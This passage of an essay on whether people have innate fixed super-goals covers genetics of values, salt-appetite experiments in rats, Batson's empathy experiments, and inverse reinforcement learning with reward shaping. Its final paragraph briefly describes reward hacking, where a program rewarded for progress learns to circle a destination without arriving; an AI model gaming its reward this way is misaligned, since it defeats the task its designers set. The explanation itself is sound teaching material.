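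Other critics stress signals from inside the body. Animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before any of them had a large cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. Just thinking of a stranger with a knife can make a person's heart race. Turner accepted that some of this probably happens, but asked how anyone knows that it gives genes access to abstract ideas.

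Byrnes's model has a similar mechanism. Learned predictors use whatever a person is thinking to forecast innate signals, such as a sweet taste in the next few seconds, and prewired circuits react to the forecasts. A child who thinks of the sweet shop feels drawn to it, although no gene specifies where in the brain the idea of a sweet shop will be. On this account, genes can influence how people feel about very abstract things, but only through what those things lead people to expect.

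Turner at first put the chance that evolution had produced circuits able to detect thoughts about other people at less than 4 per cent. After talking to another researcher, he put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at about 8 per cent, then later lowered it to 3 per cent. These are personal estimates, and the argument shows only that such access would be difficult to evolve. A super-goal would be harder to build in than an ordinary aversion, since genes would have to link the goal to an abstract idea and also give it priority over everything else the person might learn to value.

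### What heritable values show

Some evolutionary psychologists think the argument must be wrong because it also seems to imply that genes couldn't build a spine or a retina. Genes reliably build both without containing a picture of the finished structure. Turner and Pope answer that a built-in goal would require connecting a prewired circuit to something the brain will only learn later, and that building a spine doesn't.

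The critics also point out that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. If genes supplied only a few crude rewards and upbringing shaped everything else, they argue, genetic differences should matter less as people get older.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose researchers ask twins how much they value tradition, and find a correlation of 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference:

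2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40.

The remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation would reflect their shared upbringing, and the other 0.55 of the variation would come from experiences they didn't share and measurement error.

Those numbers are invented, but small effects of shared upbringing are common in adults. According to *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave a legacy, the shared environment usually has only a modest influence compared with genes, and almost none on adults' cognitive ability. Pope guesses that genes account for roughly half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He sees no conflict with Turner's argument, which is about how genes affect values and not about the size of the effect.

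*Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines values as broad goals that guide people across many situations, so the values in these studies are not super-goals. The standard model, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) note that twin studies have found genetic influences common to values and personality. They then used a score combining many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. The score's relationship with people's values rose and fell in a smooth wave around Schwartz's circle. So genes that make people more anxious may also tilt them towards some values and away from the opposite ones, without any gene being specific to one value.

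Byrnes thinks that genes usually work in this indirect way, and that this explains why heritability rises with age. He imagines Alice, whose innate drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing. As a sheltered child she never meets such ideas, so she doesn't hold them. By adulthood she has read more and lived in more places, so she is more likely to have found the views that suit her. Identical twins might be more alike at forty than at ten for the same reason.

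Byrnes also points out that an adult can be fond of thousands of things, such as a brand of chocolate, a river or a neighbour, without needing a separate gene for each. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. In support, he notes that people have only about 25,000 genes but some 100 trillion connections between neurons. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a short program can generate a very large and orderly structure.

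Even a perfect twin study would tell us little about whether people have an innate super-goal. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, and a goal that everybody had to the same degree would not vary. Genes build two eyes in almost everyone, for example, but the heritability of eye number is low because most people with one eye lost the other through injury or disease. A universal desire to survive could likewise be wholly innate and barely show up in twin data.

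High heritability also doesn't mean that a value is fixed. Short-sightedness is strongly heritable, and glasses correct it. A person who inherits a leaning towards tradition might still lose it after a good argument or a year abroad. Heritable differences in values count slightly against the view that every healthy person has the same top goal, since they suggest that genetic differences incline people towards different priorities. People could still share a top goal and differ only in how they prefer to pursue it, a possibility that twin studies neither support nor refute.

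### Sweet, bitter and salt

Better evidence for innate value comes from creatures that have had little chance to learn. Within hours of birth, before feeding could have taught them much, babies suck eagerly and relax their faces when they taste something sweet, and they grimace and push out their tongues when they taste something bitter. They do have some experience of taste before birth, because they swallow fluid in the womb that carries flavours from the mother's diet, but it is hard to see how that could have taught them to reject bitterness.

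In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the philosopher and complexity researcher Francis Heylighen (2026) explains such reactions as substitutes for natural selection. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes can spit out a poisonous berry instead of dying from it. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he calls mechanisms of this kind "vicarious selectors" and stresses that they are imperfect, since a sweet fruit may also be poisonous. The baby dislikes a taste that usually accompanied poison when its ancestors were evolving, but it has no goal of avoiding poison. The dislike also isn't simply permanent, since many of those babies grow up to enjoy coffee and beer.

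An experiment on salt shows that innate value can also extend to something learned. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the brief appearance of a metal lever would be followed by an intensely salty taste, which the researchers compare to that of the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever.

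The researchers then made the rats severely short of sodium, which the rats had never experienced, and showed them the lever again. The rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although salt that strong had always tasted unpleasant to them. Rats in this state also had raised levels of Fos, a protein that marks recent activity in neurons, in the ventral tegmentum, the nucleus accumbens and other regions involved in reward.

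A simple model of learning can't easily explain this. Suppose that a rat stores one number for the lever, its average past experience, and that this stands at −10. Salt would now feel like +10, and each new taste moves the stored number a tenth of the way towards that. After *n* tastes the value is

10 − 20 × 0.9<sup>n</sup>.

One new taste raises the lever's learned value only from −10 to −8, and the value doesn't rise above zero until the seventh taste. With no new taste it stays at −10, so the rat should still avoid the lever. But the real rats needed no new taste. They must have retained something more specific than "this lever is bad", such as "this lever means salt", and their bodies' need for sodium then gave salt a new value.

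Byrnes explains the result with his two subsystems. The rat has learned to predict both that something bad is about to happen and that it will taste salt. When its body lacks sodium, the prediction of salt leads prewired circuits to override the prediction of something bad. The genes needn't specify anything about levers, which wild rats never encountered.

Earlier experiments had similar results, so the 2013 result doesn't depend on one lever or one laboratory procedure. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that learned to associate a bitter or sour flavour with salt. When they later ran short of sodium, they sought out and drank the flavoured liquid, even though it contained no salt and they had never tasted salt in that state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* notes that salt-deprived animals also work harder at tasks that have brought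 them salt, even if they have never been deprived before.

The salt drive responds to taste and bodily state, the kinds of signal that Turner's argument allows genes to use. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reports that a lack of sodium changes the response to salt both in the hindbrain, where taste signals first arrive, and in reward circuits. Disrupting either the taste or the signal of bodily need impairs the appetite. A rat doesn't need an idea of health or survival for this drive to work.

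People's bodies change the value of things in similar ways. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, for example, food is more pleasant when we are hungry, and warmth is more pleasant when we are cold. Such shifts can look like changes of goal when only the circumstances have changed, as in the shopper's switch from ice cream to boots.

Even the salt drive isn't completely fixed. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that rats with a choice of drinks preferred mildly salty water to plain water but avoided a 2 per cent salt solution. When the stronger solution was their only drink, they drank about as much of it as they did of the mild one. That one day reduced their later appetite for salt. A day of dehydration, or of food containing 4 per cent salt, did not change their preference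 in this way. However, the experience only weakened the appetite, and the rats did not reason their way to the change.

### A hidden master

The most ambitious way to defend the idea that people have abstract super-goals is to suppose that an unconscious part of the mind has them. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, describes such a mind in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*. In his model, an unconscious "master" wants health, sex, status and power, while a conscious "slave" controls what the person does and says. The master can't act directly, but it can cause pleasure and pain and change which things the slave values as ends in themselves.

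In Dai's example, the master makes someone obsessed with number theory because success as a mathematician would bring status. Years later, the person suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and takes up politics and philanthropy. He experiences this as a discovery about what matters. In the model, his circumstances changed, and the master replaced his old final goal with one that promised more status and power.

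Dai's model explains several puzzling facts. People can sincerely say that they love mathematics for itself, because the part of the mind that speaks has no information about the part that seeks status. People who want power in order to do good often stop doing good once they have it. Many people would also refuse a brain electrode that gave them constant pleasure, even if they couldn't say why. According to the model, they would refuse because such a life would bring little sex, status or power. If the model is true, someone can revise every final goal they are aware of and still have fixed super-goals.

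But pain is hard to explain with Dai's model. One commenter on his post argued that if the master could turn pain off whenever that served its goals, torture wouldn't hurt. A prisoner who keeps silent may win great honour, and pain he can't escape does nothing to protect his health, yet he still feels it. Pain seems to follow from injury through a fairly rigid mechanism, regardless of what would be best for the sufferer's status.

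The same commenter doubted that a master that wanted status or sex would choose mathematics. A few mathematicians become famous, but far too few to explain how much talent and effort has gone into the subject. When somebody offered Newton as an example of the status it can bring, another reader pointed out that he had no children. The commenter's own explanation was that people generally tend to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, which would have been useful when one group needed skilled diggers and another needed whale hunters. Mathematics would then be a by-product of this tendency. If a mathematician's field lost all its prestige, his passion should fade on Dai's account but may well last on the commenter's.

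Turner's argument raises a further problem, because to choose number theory, the master would need to understand what status is, know that mathematicians can have it, and find the person's learned idea of number theory to make it attractive. That takes much of the intelligence Byrnes assigns to the learning part of the brain. If the master learns these things, we still have to explain how its own four goals became attached to learned ideas like power. The commenter's suggestion that the real master is evolution avoids this problem, but evolution isn't part of anyone's mind and can't respond to events in one person's life, such as a stalled career.

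Dai called this a toy model and used it to ask whose preferences a future AI should follow, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished theory of the brain. The conscious part also has more independence than the model's name suggests. Dai imagines it building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the master can delete the altruism. In that case the master's goals would be fixed but not supreme, because the altruism would prevail over them.

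The model is hard to use as evidence about real people. One reader said that he had stopped enjoying computer games when his "master" realised they brought him no status in the real world. Another replied that this was probably just him, not a master. Both explanations fit what happened. To choose between them, we would need to use measurements of status made beforehand to predict which of a person's interests will disappear.

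### The goals still on the list

The table lists the main candidates for an innate goal, what genes could plausibly supply for each, and why each is hard to treat as a fixed super-goal.

| Candidate | What could be present before learning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Aversion to pain, suffocation and other signs of danger | No sensory cue stands for death itself, and people have reason to avoid death whatever else they want. |
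| Reproduction | Attraction to certain bodies, which grows at puberty, and tenderness towards babies | Wanting descendants takes an idea that children have to learn. |
| Pleasure and the absence of pain | Signals that make some states attractive and others aversive | These signals may shape what people want without being what they want. |
| Status | Sensitivity to faces, voices and perhaps signs of approval | It is unclear which cues would pick out high rank, since its signs differ between societies. |
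| Bodily needs, such as salt, food and warmth | Circuits that respond to taste, temperature and the state of the body | Each need loses its force once the person has satisfied it. |
| Curiosity and care for others | Attention to new things and to other people | These seem to vary a good deal between people, and neither has an obvious claim to rank first. |

The strongest evidence is for bodily needs, which hardly anyone proposes as the purpose of human life. According to the preprint on cell types, researchers can also make rodents thirsty or nauseous by stimulating particular cell groups, which is consistent with separate drives. The evidence for social drives is less direct. Babies turn towards faces and speech soon after birth, which Byrnes attributes to the brainstem, but paying attention to people doesn't show a desire for their admiration. He also thinks that social drives differ between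 people, and cites sociopaths he has known who could explain what was fair but were not motivated by it. Anyone who claims that one of these drives is everybody's super-goal can't simply dismiss such people as unhealthy.

Pleasure is the hardest of the traditional candidates to rule out. Genes can build a reward signal that doesn't depend on identifying any abstract idea, and if a person acts on a thought only after it gets some kind of approval, pleasure may look like the goal behind all the others. The preprint calls pleasure, pain and drive a "neural currency" into which the brain converts competing needs. Heylighen disagrees that evolved values add up to one quantity, and describes many partly independent mechanisms that evaluate different aspects of a situation.

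Even if people compare their options in a common currency such as pleasure, getting more of that currency needn't be their goal. A family can choose between a holiday, a piano and a new roof by comparing their prices in pounds, without wanting any of them for the sake of the pounds. A newborn also lacks abstract ideas such as death or "as much pleasure as possible over my whole life". Genes could more easily build in a tendency to be drawn to whatever now promises to feel good, and that tendency may lead different people to value very different things for their own sake.

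## Testing the candidates against what people do

A newborn's grimace can show that a dislike is innate, but not which goal comes first. To learn that, we need to observe people who have to give up one goal to keep another. If a candidate goal is supreme, people would never choose to give it up for a different goal.

### Survival

If survival were strictly supreme, people would refuse to trade even a small part of their chance of living for anything else. Yet people drive 250 miles to a wedding or a football match, at roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death. A defender can say that most drivers never think about the risk, but that is hard to say of people who climb Mount Everest, where about one climber in a hundred dies. The defender then needs a weaker claim, such as that nobody would accept near-certain death for the sake of something else.

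In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died on hunger strike while demanding to be treated as political prisoners. Each had weeks to change his mind, and several joined after others had died, so impulse or ignorance can't explain their deaths. Rescuers are more numerous, but their cases are less clear-cut. The Carnegie Hero Fund, which honours civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives for others, has awarded more than 10,000 medals since 1904, about a fifth of them to people who died. Many of those people probably expected to live, and nobody has counted the emergencies in which bystanders didn't attempt a rescue.

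The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, about one death in a hundred. These deaths are weak evidence against a built-in goal of staying alive in healthy people, because many of those who died were seriously ill or in great distress. A suicidal crisis also usually passes. About nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, which suggests that a crisis can overwhelm the wish to live without ending it.

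The best reply to the hunger strikers from someone who thinks survival is an unrevisable goal is that people who believe in heaven don't expect to stop existing. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that people without such beliefs won't give up their lives. But in the early 2000s dozens of prisoners and their supporters in Turkey, mostly from Marxist groups, also died on hunger strike, and few of them can have expected an afterlife. Another reply is that the strikers hoped to live on through their nation or in people's memories. That only redefines survival, since someone who is remembered has still died, which the original goal was supposed to rule out.

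The philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes a modern version of the survival claim. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a kind and superintelligent machine that studies life on Earth and concludes that suffering outweighs happiness in nearly every creature, and that the kindest outcome would be for no more such creatures to come into existence. He predicts that people would go to war with the machine rather than accept its argument, because of what he calls "existence bias". He means that people will do "almost anything to prolong our own existence", and that they treat staying alive as the default goal in nearly every case of uncertainty, even when this is irrational. In the German version, Metzinger (2017) calls this bias a firmly anchored survival drive.

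Metzinger's claim allows for the hunger strikers. He says that people will do *almost* anything to stay alive, and that the "large majority", not everyone, could never accept the machine's conclusion. He also suggests that meditation, new drugs or brain technology might help people overcome their biases. Existence bias is therefore closer to a powerful inborn default than to a goal that always overrides others. He cites no behavioural experiments for it, and says that describing the mechanism behind it would be a major scientific achievement.

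Lukas Gloor, who researches how to reduce future suffering, sees substantial merit in the idea. But in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the scenario weighs only suffering against happiness and ignores people's life goals. A woman in constant pain may want to live long enough to finish a book, and that need not be a mistake. Gloor adds that a machine that inferred people's values from their choices would never conclude that they were biased, because it would assume they valued whatever they chose.

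### Reproduction

People whose top-level goal was to have descendants would not choose to have none. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. If that rate continued, 100 adults would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren. Expensive housing and long working hours may explain much of this, but someone who cared about descendants above all else would give up a better home or a career to have children. About 400,000 men are Catholic priests, and nearly all of them have promised to be celibate. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 47 per cent of childless American adults under 50 said they were unlikely ever to have children, and most of them said a major reason was that they didn't want any.

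Contraception is weaker evidence against a desire for children, because many of the more than 800 million women who use modern methods want children later or already have some. It does show that people often want sex without wanting pregnancy.

One reply is that parents have fewer children to give each a better start, which leads to more descendants in the long run. Researchers could check this by counting great-grandchildren, but it can't explain why some people have no children. Another reply is that a childless aunt or priest helps to raise relatives, who share some of the same genes. This might explain how a tendency to forgo children survived in our ancestors, but we can't infer from it what the priest wants, since he may never have thought about his nephews' genes.

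The reply confuses what natural selection favoured with what a person is trying to do. Some inherited tendencies became common because they led to more surviving offspring than others did. If men had inherited a desire for as many descendants as possible, they would be eager to donate to sperm banks. Instead, they inherited an attraction to certain people and often a fondness for children, which had much the same result before sperm banks and contraceptive pills existed.

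Heylighen compares evolved preferences to the measures people use to judge schools. Once exam scores become the target, teachers teach to the test, and the scores no longer reflect how much pupils understand. He notes that natural selection removes organisms whose preferences systematically mislead them. But the contraceptive pill has existed only since 1960, so selection has had little time to respond to it.

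Biologists and philosophers use the word "altruism" for different things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains. Biologists call an organism altruistic if it lowers its own expected number of descendants while raising another's, whether or not it has a mind. Most philosophers call a person altruistic if they want someone else to do well and want it for its own sake. A mother who wants only her son's happiness is an altruist in the philosophers' sense but usually not in the biologists', because by helping him she spreads her own genes. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed", but even if evolution only ever favoured genes that benefited their carriers, those genes could have built people who sincerely care about others.

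### Pleasure and self-interest

*Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May 2011) contrasts psychological egoism, the view that *all* of a person's intentional actions are ultimately self-interested, with psychological altruism, the view that only *some* people's actions need ultimately aim at another's good. A single clear case of altruism would refute egoism, but altruism is compatible with any number of selfish acts. Psychological hedonism, the version of egoism Bentham held, is the view that everyone's only final goals are to feel pleasure and avoid pain. If it is true, no one accepts pain for somebody else's sake unless they expect to feel better, or less bad, as a result.

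Batson and Shaw (1991) point out in *Evidence for Altruism* that someone who dies for others might be trying to escape guilt or hoping for a reward, so heroic deaths don't show that anyone's ultimate goal is to help others. According to an anecdote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Thomas Hobbes once gave money to a beggar and explained that relieving the man's distress had also relieved his own distress at seeing it. Nobody watching could have told whether his explanation was sincere.

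Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, attacked egoism with the example of revenge. A man may want his enemy ruined so badly that he ruins himself in the process, even though his enemy's ruin doesn't benefit him. The hedonist answers that revenge is pleasant. Butler's general reply was that it is pleasant only because the man already wanted his enemy to suffer. Without that desire, news of the enemy's bankruptcy would give him no pleasure, so the pleasure can't have created the desire.

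This shows that we can enjoy getting what we want without having wanted it for the enjoyment. It doesn't quite refute hedonism, though. The man might have learned as a child that hurting people who had hurt him felt good, and might want revenge now for the sake of that feeling. Also, some pleasures, such as a baby's first taste of something sweet, need no earlier desire.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried a different approach in their book *Unto Others* (1998). They asked which kind of parent natural selection would have favoured. Suppose a mother notices 98 per cent of the occasions when her baby needs her. If she wants the baby to be well for its own sake, noticing is enough, and she responds 98 per cent of the time. If she cares only about her own feelings, she must also expect that helping will make her feel better. If she has that expectation on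 95 per cent of those occasions, she responds

0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93,

or 93 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why Sober and Wilson thought that direct concern would be more reliable, and that parents probably evolved to have it alongside the desire for pleasure.

The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that evolution could have made the mother's expectation unshakeable. The 95 per cent would then become 100, and the hedonist would be just as good a parent. Armin Schulz, another philosopher, answered that direct concern would still be more efficient, since a mother who has it doesn't have to work out how she will feel. The argument makes hedonism less likely, but it relies on a guess about which design was available to our ancestors, so it can't replace a test on living people.

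### Would you take her place?

The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades devising such tests. He used "empathy" to mean the compassionate feeling people have for someone in need, and distinguished it from the upset and alarm that the same sight can cause. Psychologists already knew that people who feel empathy help more. Batson wanted to know whether they help for the other person's sake or, like Hobbes, to relieve their own discomfort. He realised that he could distinguish these motives by making it easy for people to leave, because leaving would relieve their discomfort just as well as helping but would do nothing for the person in need.

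Batson and his colleagues reported one of the best-known versions of this experiment in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). Forty-four female students each watched a recording that they thought was live video of another student, "Elaine", who was working with the experimenters. Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks at random moments while doing a task. After two rounds, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The research assistant then wondered aloud whether the student watching might take her place.

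To raise or lower empathy, the experimenters had given each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half the students, her values and interests closely matched their own, and for the others they were very different. To make escape easy or hard, the experimenters told some students that if they didn't want to swap, they could go, and told others that they would have to watch eight more rounds.

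| Empathy | Escape | Helping expected if students want to relieve their own discomfort | Helping expected if empathy makes them care about Elaine | Students who offered to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Low | Low | 18% |
| Low | Hard | High | High | 64% |
| High | Easy | Low | High | 91% |
| High | Hard | High | High | 82% |

The two theories disagree only about the students who felt a lot of empathy and were free to leave. Ten of those eleven offered to take the shocks, compared with two of the eleven who had little in common with Elaine and were also free to leave. If the twelve who helped would have done so whatever they read about her, random assignment would have put ten or more of them in the high-empathy group only about once in a thousand tries. Students who felt little empathy behaved much as Hobbes might have expected, and most of them helped when they would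 otherwise have had to keep watching.

The groups were so small that the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one student. But Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments of this kind, with two ways of making escape easy and two kinds of need. According to *Altruism*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, more than half a dozen experiments have now used the same logic, with consistent results.

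### Can the egoist explain it?

The students who felt close to Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her after they left the laboratory, as you would if you walked away from your mother while she was in agony. Helping would then have been the only way to get rid of their discomfort, so egoism would also predict the 91 per cent. Stocks and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to be able to forget the victim. Those who felt empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget her easily.

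Another of Batson's experiments tested whether people help in order to feel proud of themselves. Some participants who were expecting to help learned that the other person would be spared the shocks anyway. If they had wanted to feel proud, they should have been disappointed when somebody else solved the problem. Those who had felt the most empathy were pleased, whether or not they had done anything to bring it about. An egoist can still say that they wanted the pleasure of seeing someone else spared, but egoists have then had to change their explanation after each result, from relief to pride to pleasure at someone else's good luck.

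A person's past rewards don't support egoism either. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz point out that people may come to care about others because their parents once praised them for it. They call this "non-classical" altruism because the desire has a selfish source, but they still count it as altruism because the person now wants somebody else to be well. The pianist who began playing for praise and now plays for love of Schubert is in a similar position.

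A more radical objection is that empathy blurs the line between oneself and the other person, so people who help others may be helping what they see as part of themselves. In 1997 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked people to show how close they felt to someone in need by choosing among seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. They also asked how readily people would use the word "we" for the relationship. In three studies this sense of "oneness" predicted helping, and empathy added nothing to the prediction.

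Batson's group found problems with the method, and when they corrected these in two experiments, empathy again made a difference. The objection also depends on an ambiguity between being the same person as someone and being close to them. If Sophia saves money at thirty so that she can live comfortably at seventy, she is looking after herself, because the old woman will be Sophia. Two sisters who share their tastes are still two people, and the circles and the word "we" measure this kind of closeness. Hardly anyone thinks the students had the delusion that they were also the person receiving shocks on the screen.

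The students might have had a motive that was neither selfish nor altruistic, such as doing their duty or following a rule they had absorbed from their culture. Or they might have helped out of habit, without pursuing any further goal. Batson conceded that there is little clear evidence about duty as a final goal. These possibilities make it harder to prove that altruism exists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Batson hasn't yet done so. But they don't support egoism, since a student who took the shocks purely out of duty would refute it, as would one who took them for Elaine's sake.

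### Status, and help that nobody sees

If status were the top-level goal, nobody would knowingly pass up a chance to rise in other people's eyes. The mathematician Grigori Perelman turned down the Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010. Refusing made him even more famous, but calling it status-seeking is redescription again, since accepting would have counted as status-seeking too. Heylighen traces competition for wealth, power and rank to the instinct that produces pecking orders in other social animals. That is a reason to think that people have a drive for status, but not that this drive outranks all their others.

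Secrecy allows a better test, because an act that nobody knows about can't impress anyone. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and others asked students to read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend. They told some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to concentrate objectively on her writing technique. Then they unexpectedly offered the students a chance to spend time with her. In the secret version, the notes came in a sealed envelope, the questionnaires were anonymous, and Janet would never learn that anyone had turned her down. In the public version, Janet and the experimenter would know if a student declined.

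If people help to avoid looking bad, empathy should lead to more helping only when others will find out. But the students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time in both versions.

This result has not held up well. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates, having published their plan in advance. Neither the instructions about empathy nor the secrecy significantly changed how much the students helped. The estimated effect of the instructions was near zero, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a moderate effect. Students who said they felt more empathy did help more. The researchers called the replication partly successful, although they had written in an earlier draft (McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe, 2022) that the results "sit uneasily"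 with the original ones.

The link between empathy and helping is fairly secure. A 2018 online study of 680 people, also with a plan published in advance, found it clearly. But the link alone doesn't establish people's motives, because kind people might both feel more empathy and help more. To show that empathy *causes* helping, researchers have to change how much empathy people feel, and the usual method may not work as intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 2018 study suggests that asking people to imagine someone's feelings adds little or no empathy, while asking them to stay objective reduces it. Batson's experiment with Elaine tried to raise empathy through similar values rather than these instructions, so the problem doesn't directly affect it, but an independent team should repeat the experiment with several hundred people.

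The replication also counts against the view that status is the supreme goal. Its participants mostly understood whether their choice would be secret, yet those who could refuse unseen didn't help noticeably less. Among people who like to display their moral character in public, however, helping seemed to reflect a wish to avoid disapproval, while among those who endorsed a principle of caring for others it seemed to reflect real concern. This is easier to explain if the desire for approval varies in strength from person to person than if it governs everyone.

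A sealed envelope can hide a decision from other people, but many people believe that an all-knowing God sees what they do and may punish them for refusing to help. Neither Batson's experiments nor the replication ruled out fear of such punishment as a motive. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing believers with people who expect no divine punishment.

Toddlers are another possible test, because sophisticated concern for reputation seems to develop later and so is unlikely to be why they help. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an unfamiliar adult has dropped. They do it unasked and without a reward, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. Toddlers also help when their parents aren't there, and rewarding them can make them less willing to help later. But their parents may have praised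 such behaviour before, so these studies control for selfish motives less tightly than Batson's do.

### Goals that lose and drives that remain

The survival and reproduction claims fail in any form strict enough to test, and the evidence against the other two is good but not conclusive. No single ranking of the four goals fits everyone either, since a soldier who deserts puts his life above his honour, while a comrade who stays and dies puts his honour first. Each person might still have a supreme goal of his own, but that goal need not be built in. The Irish hunger strikers may have put their cause above everything else, but they acquired that cause during their lives.

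None of this is strong evidence against the idea that people have fixed inborn drives that other goals can outweigh. A celibate priest can still feel sexual desire, a climber can still fear falling, and a hunger striker still feels hungry, even though each acts on a different goal.

Another of Batson's experiments, in 1983, shows that which drive prevails can depend on the stakes. The experimenters told students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". As they expected, even students who reported a good deal of empathy for the victim tended to help only when they couldn't easily leave. If avoiding pain were everyone's supreme goal, the students who were free to leave Elaine should have refused the milder shocks as well.

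## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the final goal

Hunger strikers and celibate priests show that people can act against survival and reproduction, but inferring what people ultimately want from their choices is harder. Computer scientists call one version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a number, and a machine learns by trial and error to get the highest total. In the inverse problem, researchers observe the behaviour and try to infer the reward function. In this section, the reward function represents a person's final goals, not the reward signal in the brain.

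Economists work on much the same problem, and the methods can be very useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The researchers didn't need to know why anyone was travelling, and they couldn't have learned it from the trips.

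In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) hoped that methods for inferring rewards from behaviour could reveal what a natural system is trying to maximise. But they found that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour the best choice. An extreme case, mentioned in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every behaviour equally good.

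Ng and Russell suggested choosing among the candidate reward functions by picking one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule is sensible for teaching a robot, but a person's real goal need not be the one that gives her choices the largest advantage over the alternatives.

### A walk to the market

Suppose a woman can go from home to a market, and from the market to a meal. At each step she can go on or wait. She discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a point one step away is worth 0.9 points to her now, and a point two steps away is worth 0.81.

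On one account of her behaviour, she wants only the meal and gets 1 point for reaching it. Call this the meal goal. On another, which we can call the mixed goal, each step also brings an extra amount

0.9 × P(next place) − P(current place),

where P, the "potential", is 0.5 for the market and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Meal goal | Mixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go from home to the market | 0 | 0.45 |
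| Wait at the market | 0 | −0.05 |
| Go from the market to the meal | 1 | 0.5 |

A woman with the mixed goal behaves in the same way as a woman who wants only the meal, even though she enjoys arriving at the market, gets slightly bored if she stays there, and enjoys the meal less. At the market, the meal goal makes going on worth 1 and waiting one step first worth 0.9. With the mixed goal, going on is worth 0.5 and waiting first is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.40. At home, both goals make leaving at once worth 0.9 and waiting one step worth 0.81. Under either goal, going on is therefore better than waiting by 0.1 at the market and by 0.09 at home.

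The extra amounts work like a loan. She borrows 0.45 on reaching the market and owes 0.5 by the next step. If she leaves, she repays the 0.5. If she waits, she pays 0.05 in interest and owes 0.5 again one step later. Whatever she does, the loan and its repayments have a total value of zero when she sets out from home. If she starts at the market, she begins with a debt of 0.5 that no choice of hers can change.

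If we added roads, shops or a river to the map, the extra amounts would still cancel along every route. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a difference in potential in this way never changes which behaviour is best. They also showed that multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour when we know nothing more about the environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) specify that the potential has to be zero wherever the journey ends. Otherwise she could end it with part of the loan unpaid.

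Engineers call this technique reward shaping and use it to speed up training by rewarding a machine for progress as well as success. It goes wrong if the reward for progress is not later taken back. Suppose the woman got 0.45 every time she arrived at the market and always kept it. She could then walk back and forth between home and the market for ever, which would be worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37. Going straight to the meal would be worth only 1.35, so she would never eat. Similarly, designers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving.

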